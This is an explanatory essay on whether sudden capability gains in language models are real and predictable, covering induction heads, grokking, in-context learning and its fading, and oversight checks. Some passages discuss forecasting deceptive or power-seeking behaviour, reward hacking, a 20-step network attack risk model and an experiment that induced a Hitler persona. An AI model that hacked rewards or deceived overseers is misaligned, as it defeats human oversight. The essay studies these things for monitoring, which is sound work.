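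"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports that two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact text matching, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench. That share is harder to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those metrics. The paper's image experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

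Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was near chance. But on three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent at the point where accuracy began to rise sharply. They also tried metrics that give partial credit on three such tasks, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that some of those metrics have thresholds of their own. BLEU, a common measure of overlap between two texts, can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the score depends on matching runs of four words.

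The metric objection therefore explains many of the original examples but doesn't rule out real jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that language models can't have emergent abilities, and they could not query several of the models behind the original claims. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully refute the idea of emergence.

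### Abrupt changes inside the model

Evidence for a real internal transition has to come from something other than an all-or-nothing score. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on streams of numbers that interleave segments from several sequences. Each sequence follows its own rule and has an arbitrary label that marks each of its segments. When a label reappears, the model should resume that sequence where it left off.

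The model has to use the label to predict the first number after it, but it can predict the later numbers without the label, by identifying which sequence the first number fits. The models learned to predict the later numbers much earlier in training than the first one. The researchers traced the connections responsible and found separate circuits for the two abilities. They measured squared error, which has no threshold, so strict scoring did not cause the gap in timing. They saw a similar gap on a translation task in checkpoints of OLMo, a much larger language model. Averaging the error over all positions would have combined two abilities that the models learned at different times.

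Some thresholds follow from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. The result does show that a threshold can exist regardless of the metric. But developers choose the number of layers, so such a threshold should be easier to anticipate than one that appears partway through training. It's also unclear how many useful abilities depend so strictly on depth.

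Averaging scores across training runs can also hide a sudden gain. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same design and data can end up with different abilities. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some discontinuities persist as a split between runs. Suppose that at one model size two runs in ten acquire a skill completely and the other eight don't acquire it at all, and that at a larger size the split is five and five. The average score rises gradually from 20 to 50 per cent, even though no single model is half-skilled. A developer who makes only one expensive run gets a model with either the whole skill or none of it.

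### Forecasting a jump

Attempts to forecast steep rises have had mixed results. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* extrapolated scores on BIG-Bench and found that the error grew gradually as the forecast reached further ahead. Individual tasks were far more erratic than the benchmark as a whole, and some departed clearly from the S-shaped curves Epoch fitted to them, though the single-task forecasts still beat chance and a simple baseline. These forecasts are useful for planning, but an average over many skills is a poor substitute for a forecast of the one dangerous skill an overseer is worried about.

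Overall loss is a weak guide to performance on particular tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that as overall loss falls, some tasks improve steadily, others level off and some get worse. One reason is that overall loss is an average over every token. Suppose a new skill affects one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Overall loss then falls by only 0.0004, which is easy to miss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a separate network to extrapolate a task's accuracy from its past accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. This requires earlier results on the task, so somebody must already have thought to test for the skill.

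A flat overall score may also hide opposing changes on easy and hard questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the two. As models grow, performance on the hard questions first gets worse and then better, while performance on the easy ones rises, dips and then improves steadily. If a test is half easy and half hard, and the score on the easy half rises from 30 to 40 per cent while the score on the hard half falls from 30 to 20, the overall score stays at 30. The trends reverse at roughly the point where the overall score starts to climb, which offers a basis for predicting the climb. The evidence comes from certain multiple-choice tasks, and it isn't obvious how to sort the steps of a long, open-ended task by difficulty.

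### Whether, but not when

In 2022, the researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda applied the idea of smooth underlying curves to the sharp left turn. They pointed to seven BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy rose sharply at some model size, although the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) had been rising smoothly. They suggested that developers could track the log-likelihood of deception or power-seeking in the same way, and anticipate such behaviour before any model was capable of it. For example, a developer might write a deceptive reply to a request and record the probability that successively larger models assign to it.

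Readers asked what value on the smooth curve would signal the jump. Perez and Nanda said they expected to predict whether a behaviour would appear, but not exactly when. They saw the trend mainly as a way to persuade people to be careful before scaling up further, and to show alignment researchers which problems were likely to arise.

One defender thought that even the timing might be predictable for someone who knew how the task defined success, how long the answers were and how much the model's preferences varied between questions. He proposed testing this by showing forecasters only the results of small models and asking them to predict those of large ones. Such a prediction is plausible for the 20-step task. Someone who measures a per-step reliability of 0.80 and knows the number of steps can work out that the completion rate will pass a third when reliability reaches 0.95. For deception,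 nobody knows how many steps there are or what counts as a correct one.

A more damaging criticism was that Perez and Nanda had shown smooth curves for tasks on which accuracy jumped, but not for tasks on which it stayed flat. Suppose log-likelihood rises on all of 100 tasks and accuracy jumps on seven. Rising log-likelihood would then give warning of all seven jumps, but it would also give a false warning on each of the other 93 tasks. Its false-alarm rate, the share of tasks without a jump on which it gives a warning, would be 100 per cent. Testing whether the signal is useful would require comparing both groups of tasks.

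Critics also doubted that anyone would choose the right curve in advance. A smooth measure is easy to find once a skill has appeared, because by then researchers know which questions and which prompt to use. One critic's example was a logic puzzle called Web of Lies. With a standard prompt, PaLM models of every size scored about 50 per cent, which is chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. When the prompt led the models to reason step by step, scores climbed smoothly with size from about 45 to nearly 100 per cent.

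A rising log-likelihood for a worrying behaviour can also mislead because larger models are better at producing coherent text of every kind. In the multiple-choice tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together at first, and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the log-probability of the right answer would therefore have seen steady progress before the models favoured right answers over wrong ones. A better measure for deception would compare the log-likelihood of the deceptive reply with that of an equally fluent honest one.

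The dispute also concerned what happens inside the model. A critic pointed out that smooth loss doesn't imply smooth learning, since induction heads (attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it) form abruptly but barely affect total loss. The defender replied that the BIG-Bench curves for accuracy and log-likelihood came from the same questions, so a single gradual process probably drove both. That is a reasonable answer for those tasks. But he accepted that a large model probably goes through many transitions that matter for a particular task and don't visibly affect total loss. He also thought that if a capability did surprise people, they would probably find afterwards that they hadn't known what to measure.

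The critics have the stronger argument about dangerous behaviours, because nobody has yet agreed on a measure, let alone checked it against cases where the behaviour failed to appear. Perez and Nanda's approach is much more promising for skills that break down into steps with clear right answers.

### Checking a claimed gain

Suppose an agent's completion rate on a 20-step task rises from 1 to 36 per cent between two checkpoints. Overseers should confirm that both tests used the same questions, prompts, tools and time limits, since better elicitation alone can raise a score. They can then mark each step separately in the saved outputs. If reliability per step rose from 0.80 to 0.95, the agent has improved substantially, but the completion rate rose so steeply in large part because the task is long.

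Overseers should test intermediate checkpoints, with enough questions to measure low success rates. If reliability climbs steadily across those checkpoints, the gain looked sudden because the developer measured too rarely. If reliability still jumps between closely spaced checkpoints, and does so again in a run with different random starting weights, an internal transition becomes a much better explanation. For a gain that comes from context, overseers can run the same test on successive versions of the agent's notes.

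Identifying a sudden gain also requires a forecast, with a margin of error, written down before the later result is known. A gain counts as sudden if it clearly exceeds that forecast, shows up on a metric that gives partial credit, and still appears when more points in between are measured. Few of the original examples of emergent abilities would meet these criteria, because they came from a handful of model sizes and mostly from metrics that give no partial credit. A comparison of two released models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, also has too few data points if nobody outside the company can test the versions in between.

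A gain that fails this test can still be dangerous. If breaking into a hospital's network takes 20 steps and an attack that stops at the sixteenth does little damage, the hospital has no reason to care about partial credit. The rise from 1 to 36 per cent then accurately describes how its risk has changed, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about, which in this case is whether the attack is completed.

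Overseers in that position need to track reliability per step for early warning and completed attacks for the size of the danger. They should also allow for repeated attempts. At a per-step reliability of 0.70, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.80 the chance is about 69 per cent, although the success rate in a test of single attempts would still be only 1 per cent.

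## How the ability to learn in context appears during training

Language models can acquire much of their ability to learn in context during a short stretch of training. Researchers understand this abrupt gain better than any other in language models, because they have found a component that forms at the same time and they can explain how the component works. The gain is also the closest known counterpart to a scenario that Krakovna and colleagues imagined, in which a general learning procedure replaces a collection of narrow heuristics.

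### How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the context. At the current token, an attention head computes a query, which describes what to look for, and compares it with each earlier token's key, which describes what that token contains. The better the match, the more information the head copies from that token.

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, continues for a while, and reaches A again. The model predicts B with two heads in different layers:

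1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks one place back from every token. At B it finds A, and it adds to B's activations a mark that means "the token before this one was A".
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer looks for a token with that mark, and finds B.
3. The later head, which is the induction head, copies the identity of B to the current position. This raises the probability of B as the next token.

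The procedure works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, because the pairing comes entirely from the context. This makes it a very simple learning algorithm. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified such heads by giving models a random sequence twice and checking which heads helped predict the repeat. They found that some of these heads also matched tokens that were similar but not identical, which could support more abstract pattern completion.

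A model with one layer can't normally do this. All its heads read the tokens before any head has moved information between them, so the key at B describes only B and its position, and a search for "preceded by A" finds no match. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each token's key was a blend of its own key and the previous token's, which directly supplied the missing information about the previous token. One-layer models then developed substantial in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In theory, one layer can suffice if the model's internal representation is exponentially wider, but ordinary models get the ability from a second layer.

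### The transition in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, a window that covered 1 to 2 per cent of training for the large models, and stayed there for the rest of the run. Before the rise, the models gave the correct token at most 16 per cent more probability at position 500 than at position 50, on a geometric average. Afterwards, they gave it about 49 per cent more.

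Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss briefly fell unusually fast, leaving a small bump in the curve. Loss gives partial credit, so the jump was not produced by an all-or-nothing metric. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the window either. The change also made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at finishing the word "Dursleys" after it had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

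The same kind of jump is easier to see in a small model trained on one task. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to label an item using labelled examples in its context. It first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the context, which is better than guessing among all five possible labels. Then, as induction heads formed, its loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero and its accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

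The causal evidence is strong for small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for those, so the evidence there is correlational. Training might instead have taught those models to combine the work of several layers, which would have produced induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Later research found that different heads, called function vector heads, carry out the few-shot learning GPT-3 is known for. Induction heads explain the jump in Olsson's score fairly well, but not everything a current model can learn from its context.

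Later work on ordinary text has also found this transition. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, examined models with 50 million to 7 billion weights and found that the transition's timing depended on the batch size (how many texts the model reads per update) and the context length, but not significantly on model size. The data also had to contain enough repetition. Models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads, probably because such short texts seldom repeat a pair of tokens. At a fixed context length, training on texts with more repeated pairs produced stronger heads.

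The transition comes so early in training that a developer can miss it. The first public checkpoint of the OLMo model family comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably after the transition. Someone with only the public checkpoints would find the ability already present in the first one and see no jump.

### Why a head can start copying suddenly

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of why the previous-token head, the first half of the mechanism, appears abruptly. They trained a one-layer network with a single attention head to output, at each position, the token one place back. They varied P, the number of training sequences, and trained separate networks at each value. The jump they describe is therefore a difference between networks trained on different amounts of data.

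They compared two kinds of attention. Softmax attention, the standard kind, raises e to the power of each match score and divides each result by the total, so the weights on all the tokens add up to 1. Linear attention uses the scores directly as weights.

| Training sequences (P) | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Spread evenly over all tokens | Contributes nothing |
| 100 | Still even | Spread evenly over all tokens |
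| 300 | Copying appears and the loss drops sharply | Copying begins |
| 800 | Clear copying pattern | Clear copying pattern |

With softmax attention, the transition near P = 300 is discontinuous. With linear attention, the head starts attending to the whole context in a continuous transition, at about P = 23 in theory and about 100 in experiments. Copying then gradually replaces uniform attention from roughly P = 300 or 400 onwards.

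The exponential in softmax may explain why the change is sudden. If the right token in a 25-token sequence scores s higher than the others, its weight is eˢ/(eˢ + 24). That weight is 4 per cent with no advantage, only 10 per cent with an advantage of 1, and 86 per cent with an advantage of 5. In the theory, departing from even attention carries a penalty that grows with s², while the benefit depends on the resulting weight, so a slight preference for the right token brings little benefit. Nearly even attention is the best compromise until there are enough training sequences for the benefit of a strong preference to outweigh its penalty. The best solution then jumps to a strong preference without passing through the weak ones in between.

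Lavie and colleagues conclude that observers would get no warning of the softmax transition, although their formula predicts where it occurs from the sequence length, the vocabulary size and a few training settings. The theory covers only one layer and a task in which training gives the network the right token to copy. It doesn't show that a complete induction head in a language model must form discontinuously.

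### Memorising tasks or learning new ones

Working out an unfamiliar rule from examples is much harder than copying a token, and whether a model learns to do it depends heavily on how many different tasks it is trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with an eight-dimensional version of the regression problem described earlier. Each task was a hidden rule w, a list of eight numbers. The model read up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x plus random noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it.

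The researchers fixed a set of M rules for training, then tested each model both on those rules and on new ones. They compared its predictions with two ideal methods. A memorising predictor knows only the M training rules and averages them, giving each rule a weight proportional to

exp(−(total squared error of the rule)/(2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A rule whose total squared error is 1 unit higher than another's gets about a seventh of the weight. The alternative, ridge regression, estimates the rule directly from the examples:

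ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs and y the outputs. It works for rules that were never in the training set.

With up to about 64 training rules, the model behaved like the memorising predictor, doing well on those rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, its predictions moved smoothly towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then trained models on more data without adding rules, raising the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and 1,024 over the same 500,000 steps. With up to 2¹⁴ rules (16,384), the extra data made the models less like ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ rules (32,768) or more, it made them more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

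Raventós and colleagues infer that the smooth change would become a true jump with unlimited data per rule, but no actual training run reaches that limit. Even so, the effect of extra data reverses at the threshold. A developer who added data to a model just below it would get a better memoriser, while one who did so just above it would get a model better at learning new rules. The variety of the training data therefore determines whether the same architecture fits the account of in-context learning as selecting among known tasks or the account of it as running a learning algorithm, both described earlier.

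Variety also depends on how different the tasks are from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew ten-dimensional rules from a cap on a sphere, where each point is a direction the rule can take. Models trained on narrow caps did well only on rules from inside the cap. Once the cap's half-angle (the angle from its centre to its edge) reached about 120 degrees, models did well on every part of the sphere, including rules pointing in the opposite direction from the cap's centre. With noisy outputs, this happened at about 135 degrees.

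These angles make the training data sound more limited than it was. In ten dimensions, a cap with a half-angle of 120 degrees covers about 94 per cent of the sphere's surface, and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99 per cent. The models learned to handle rules in the missing region, but only after training on rules from nearly all of the sphere.

### In-context learning can fade

A model that has learned to use its context can stop doing so if training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models to label handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each context contained eight labelled images, three of which belonged to the same class as the image the model had to label. A model could copy the label from a matching image. It could also memorise the labels in its weights, because each class always had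 the same label.

To find out whether a model was using the context or recalling memorised labels, the researchers gave it contexts in which they had randomly relabelled two classes as 0 and 1. Memorised labels were useless on this test, so only a model that used the context could beat chance. Accuracy rose early in training and later fell, while the training loss kept improving. Most runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the decline, so the ability had looked permanent.

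Deeper models lost the ability to learn in context at a similar rate. Having more classes slowed this decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the ability also persisted when the context contained the same example as the question. In that case, copying no longer had a lasting disadvantage compared with memorising.

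*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both the fading and the diversity threshold by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, using experiments on regression, classification and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks but requires a more complex solution. Models tend to use a simpler, general solution early in training, and switch to the more accurate one later if its advantage has had time to add up.

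In a simplified version of their argument, a model switches to memorising after about K/g training examples, where K is the extra complexity of memorising and g is the loss it saves per example. If K is 10,000 and g is 0.01, the switch comes after a million examples. Doubling the number of tasks raises K, because there is more to memorise, and lowers g, because memorising gives less of an advantage. If K doubles and g halves, the switch comes after four million examples, four times as late. This matches Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that the time before in-context learning fades grows faster than the number of tasks. A model with enough variety in its training data might therefore never switch to memorising in a run of realistic length.

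### Grokking

Singh and colleagues point out that grokking is the opposite change. A model memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer unseen questions correctly. Power, Burda and colleagues named the effect in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small models on tables of arithmetic. In one experiment, a model was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. It fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half, with little sign of progress before 100,000.

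Graphs of grokking usually put training steps on a logarithmic axis, which makes the late rise look very steep. On a linear axis, the steps from 100,000 to a million would fill nine-tenths of a million-step run. The generalisation was late, but whether it was sudden depends on how often someone tested the model.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number as a rotation around a circle and combined two rotations with identities such as

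cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

where w sets how far each unit turns the circle. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the remainder comes out automatically. This works for every pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training data.

The network memorised first because it could do so quickly. It then built the rotation circuit gradually, while memorised answers still dominated its output. Training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with smaller weights. A memorised table needs a separate answer for each of about 3,800 training pairs, whereas one rotation circuit handles all 12,769 possible pairs. Weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers, and the score on unseen pairs rose sharply. Because the circuit had begun developing long before then, a developer who knew what to measure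 could in principle have anticipated the rise.

Weight penalties favoured the general solution both here and in Singh's experiments, where they seemed to stop in-context learning from fading. But for grokking to occur, the model has to see a small dataset over and over, and training has to continue long after the model fits it. Pretraining on huge amounts of text repeats most passages only a few times, if at all. Fine-tuning on a small set of problems is closer to the conditions in which researchers first saw grokking.

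### Strategies found by reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text always supplies the right next token, but reinforcement learning can only reward strategies that the model has tried. If a model uses a successful strategy in one attempt in a million, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that the strategy will appear at least once in 100,000 attempts. If every attempt fails and receives the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce, and the score stays flat.

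Once the strategy does appear, its use can grow rapidly. Take a system that chooses between two strategies, of which only one earns a reward. Let p be the probability that it chooses the rewarded one, and let training adjust a single preference score by gradient steps on the average reward. On average, p then grows at the rate

dp/dt = η·p²·(1 − p)²

where t is the amount of training and η is the learning rate. When p is small, doubling it makes the growth about four times as fast. With η set to 1, p takes about 9,000 units of training to rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, 900 to reach 1 per cent, 95 to reach 10 per cent and only 27 more to reach 90 per cent. The rise from 1 to 90 per cent takes up little more than 1 per cent of the whole period. Someone testing the system every 1,000 units would probably see failure at one test and success at the next.

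Developers can make the improvement less abrupt by rewarding partial progress or showing the system successful examples. Many training methods also rescale rewards so that rare successes count for more, which shortens the flat period. A pretrained language model starts with a reasonable chance of trying many strategies that people have written about. A long flat period is most likely when a strategy needs an unusual combination of steps and earns reward only at the end.

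Training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward, even if that behavior exploits a flaw in the scoring. This is called reward hacking, and Olsson and colleagues mention it as a safety problem that can emerge abruptly.

### From small experiments to large models

The evidence that these results apply to large models is strongest for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues found them forming on natural text across a wide range of model sizes, with similar timing in models that shared a batch size and context length. The other results rely much more on artificial tasks. Raventós and colleagues could count their regression rules exactly, but they note that it's unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, so nobody can easily check whether a language model is above the threshold. In-context learning may also be less likely to fade in language models, because Singh's models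 had a fixed set of labels to memorise, while natural text keeps introducing new names and situations that a model can handle only by using the context.

Caution is also needed because many small experiments train models directly on sets of examples with a rule to infer. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* that this is a different phenomenon from the in-context learning that appears when a large model learns only to predict its data. They cite a model trained on linear and cosine functions that failed on combinations of the two, whereas large language models adapt to a much wider range of problems.

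Breslow and colleagues also tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict DNA sequences, on 100 artificial rules for transforming strings of eight symbols. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, as it did for the Qwen3 language models. This suggests that large-scale prediction can produce in-context learning without human language or explicit training for it. But Breslow and colleagues tested finished models, so their result doesn't show whether the ability appeared abruptly during training.

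Large models also learn many skills at once, and a sum of abrupt changes can look smooth. Suppose a model learns skills one at a time, from the most useful to the least, and each appears suddenly. If the kth skill reduces the loss by 1/k² units, the remaining removable loss after n skills is about 1/n. The first skill removes about 61 per cent of the total removable loss, but the 101st removes only about 1 per cent of what remains, and the 1,001st about 0.1 per cent. After the first few skills, the loss curve looks smooth even though the model gained each skill suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists this kind of account, known as skill quantisation, among the solvable models of emergence.

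The induction bump is consistent with this, since repeated text is so common that learning to exploit it changes a large share of the model's predictions at once. By contrast, Olsson and colleagues expect a skill such as arithmetic to be almost invisible on the loss curve. Nobody has shown that large models gain most of their skills in sudden steps, and a smooth loss curve can't show whether they do.

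## What a model with fixed weights can gain from its context and its notes

Training gives a model the ability to learn in context. To measure how much a trained model gains from this, researchers hold its weights fixed and vary the worked examples, records of its own attempts, or notes from earlier work that it reads. The extra context added almost nothing in some of these experiments and multiplied the model's score in others, though usually on a narrow range of tasks.

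### What more examples add

The first few examples usually help most. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025), researchers added up to 20 examples one at a time in random orders, and on average most of the improvement came within the first eight. Accuracy changed much less regularly in individual orders, so the average curve is smoother than what happens in any one conversation. With a single example, accuracy depended heavily on which example was used, and a bad choice could make it lower than with no example.

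Current models can read hundreds or thousands of examples at once. *MatheMagic* (2025) gave models arithmetic problems with altered rules, which they had to infer from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano improved steadily until about 32 examples and then levelled off. Two much smaller Qwen models showed no clear improvement with any number of examples.

Small models often get worse when the context grows very long. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, reached 32.7 per cent on the altered arithmetic and then dropped sharply beyond 128 examples. In *AdapShot* (2026), the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 per cent on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with 256 examples but 73 per cent with 512. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), every model improved and then declined, and accuracy fell sharply beyond 900 examples even for the larger ones.

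*MachineLearningLM* (2025) measured how much commercial models gain from more examples in the prompt. When the number of examples rose from 8 to 512, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7 per cent in accuracy and its o3-mini about 1.8 per cent, though o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. A model that the researchers had trained further for many-example prompts gained over 15 per cent and kept improving up to 1,024 examples.

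The range from 8 to 512 covers six doublings, so the specially trained model gained about 2.5 per cent per doubling and GPT-5-mini about 0.8. The DNA models that Breslow and colleagues tested also improved roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples. Such a curve has the form

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₂(n)

where n is the number of examples and b is the gain per doubling. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples then adds no more than going from one to two. This is the reverse of a runaway gain, because each further step needs twice as much evidence as the one before.

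One reason for the slowdown is redundancy. *From Few to Many* (2025) found, on three reasoning tasks, that a small number of well-chosen examples could match or beat the full set. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, give a formula for the loss in a simplified regression problem. If the examples in a context resemble one another, ℓ of them are worth only as much as

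ℓ_eff = ℓ·(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise and k₂ measures how strongly the examples are correlated, with a value of 1 if they are independent. With ρ at 0.25 and k₂ at 5, 1,000 examples do the work of about 238. The formula assumes that the new question is unrelated to the examples. When the question resembles the latest examples, the correlation helps, especially in models with softmax attention. An agent's log of its own attempts is probably highly correlated, since each attempt tends to resemble the previous one.

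Some of the gain may come from skills the model already has rather than from new learning. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a finding that example problems can improve performance substantially even without their solutions. Unsolved problems can't show the model how to get the answers, so they may work by cueing existing skills.

### How steady evidence can flip behaviour

A model's average accuracy can rise slowly while its behaviour on a particular question changes quickly. The Bayesian account of in-context learning, described earlier, explains how. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If they start at L₀ and each example adds a fixed amount s, the probability after n examples is

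p(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−(L₀ + s·n)))

If L₀ is −4.8 and s is 0.8, the probability is under 1 per cent with no examples, 8 per cent after three, 50 per cent after six and 92 per cent after nine. In general, the probability reaches 50 per cent after −L₀/s examples, and it takes about 4.4/s examples to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, or five and a half here.

A 2026 experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B produced a curve of this shape. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the context with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, written as questions with first-person answers. One answer gave a birthplace in Austria near the German border. The researchers then asked the model for details such as its name and its parents' names. The share of answers that matched Hitler reached 50 per cent at about six facts and nearly 100 per cent by 15. Another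 model rated the alignment of its answers to unrelated questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from about 92 to about 53, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts.

The post has two versions, which differ on how quickly the change happens. One says the model starts to identify as Hitler after 5 to 10 facts, while in the other Berczi and colleagues say it takes about 10. Both put the midpoint at about six.

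The facts changed the model's persona rather than its capabilities. The model had already learned who Hitler was in training, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the facts let it do anything it couldn't do before. A reader who tried to repeat the experiment found that the model commented on the exercise, and the researchers agreed that the in-context effect is largely role-play. Even 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced almost no change, which suggests that the context has to point to a character the model learned well in training.

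A gain in capability could follow the same curve if the examples showed which of several known methods solves a problem. The gain could also depend on how the question is worded. When Berczi and colleagues put tags around the Hitler facts and added untagged answers from an ordinary assistant, the model took on the persona mainly for questions that carried the tag. A tester who left out the tag would have seen much more ordinary behaviour.

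### Learning by trial and error

When a problem has never been solved, so that no worked examples exist, an agent can still try something, receive a score, and try again with the attempt and its score in its context. This is in-context reinforcement learning, a term that Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022 with a method called algorithm distillation. They trained a model on records of other systems improving through reinforcement learning, so that it learned to continue the improvement. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) recount in *Reward Is Enough* that this kind of model also improved at new bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The best options were the opposite of those in its training, so it couldn't have succeeded by recalling old answers.

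Most early work used small models trained from scratch for games or robotics. Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models could learn this way without special training. Their software puts all previous attempts and their scores in the context, then prompts the model to try again, alternately instructing it to try something new and to build on the best attempts.

One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the game and scored its own steps from 0 to 3, without access to the correct result. The researchers ran 50 trials on each of 100 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

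| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step attempt | 6% |
| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its failures) | 44% |
| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answer) | 47% |
| Best-of-N (independent attempts, with a true checker choosing the best) | 49% |
| Past attempts and scores in the context | 90% |

The gap between 49 and 90 per cent is large, and the model reached 90 per cent within 50 attempts. This doesn't show that the model had become reliable at these puzzles, because one success was enough to count, and the success rate of the current attempt rose and fell as the instructions alternated. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the method scored about 20 per cent higher than the alternatives.

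The advantage was smaller for a model that already reasons at length. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B's score rose from 22.5 to 46.7 per cent. In its thinking mode, the score rose from 66.6 to 80.0 per cent, but Self-Refine scored higher, at 83.3.

Song and colleagues also asked a model to write the abstracts of scientific papers published after its training data ended. Its only feedback was a score for overlap with the real abstract. The model improved over 200 attempts, while Best-of-N and Reflexion soon levelled off. It couldn't have memorised these abstracts, so the improvement is good evidence that it extracted information from the scores.

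In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue that the scores usually make little difference. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its past attempts on programming tasks and ScienceWorld with true, reversed, random or no scores. All four versions beat a model with no memory, and their improvement curves were almost the same. They then gave six models the same five attempts at each programming task and changed only the scores. Of 360 model-task pairings, 213 showed no improvement over fresh sampling, 133 improved no more with true scores than with false ones, and only 14 did best with true scores. This count treats a tie as evidence that the scores don't matter, so 14 may be an underestimate.

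The attempts themselves seemed to help because the model imitated them. When it could see ten stored attempts, 34.3 per cent of its programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3 per cent when it had no memory. True scores made it copy good attempts more and bad ones less, but a score changed the probability of repeating an attempt by at most about 14 per cent as much as showing the attempt did. Labelling every attempt a failure reduced copying only slightly. Position mattered much more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised the share of outputs that copied it from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

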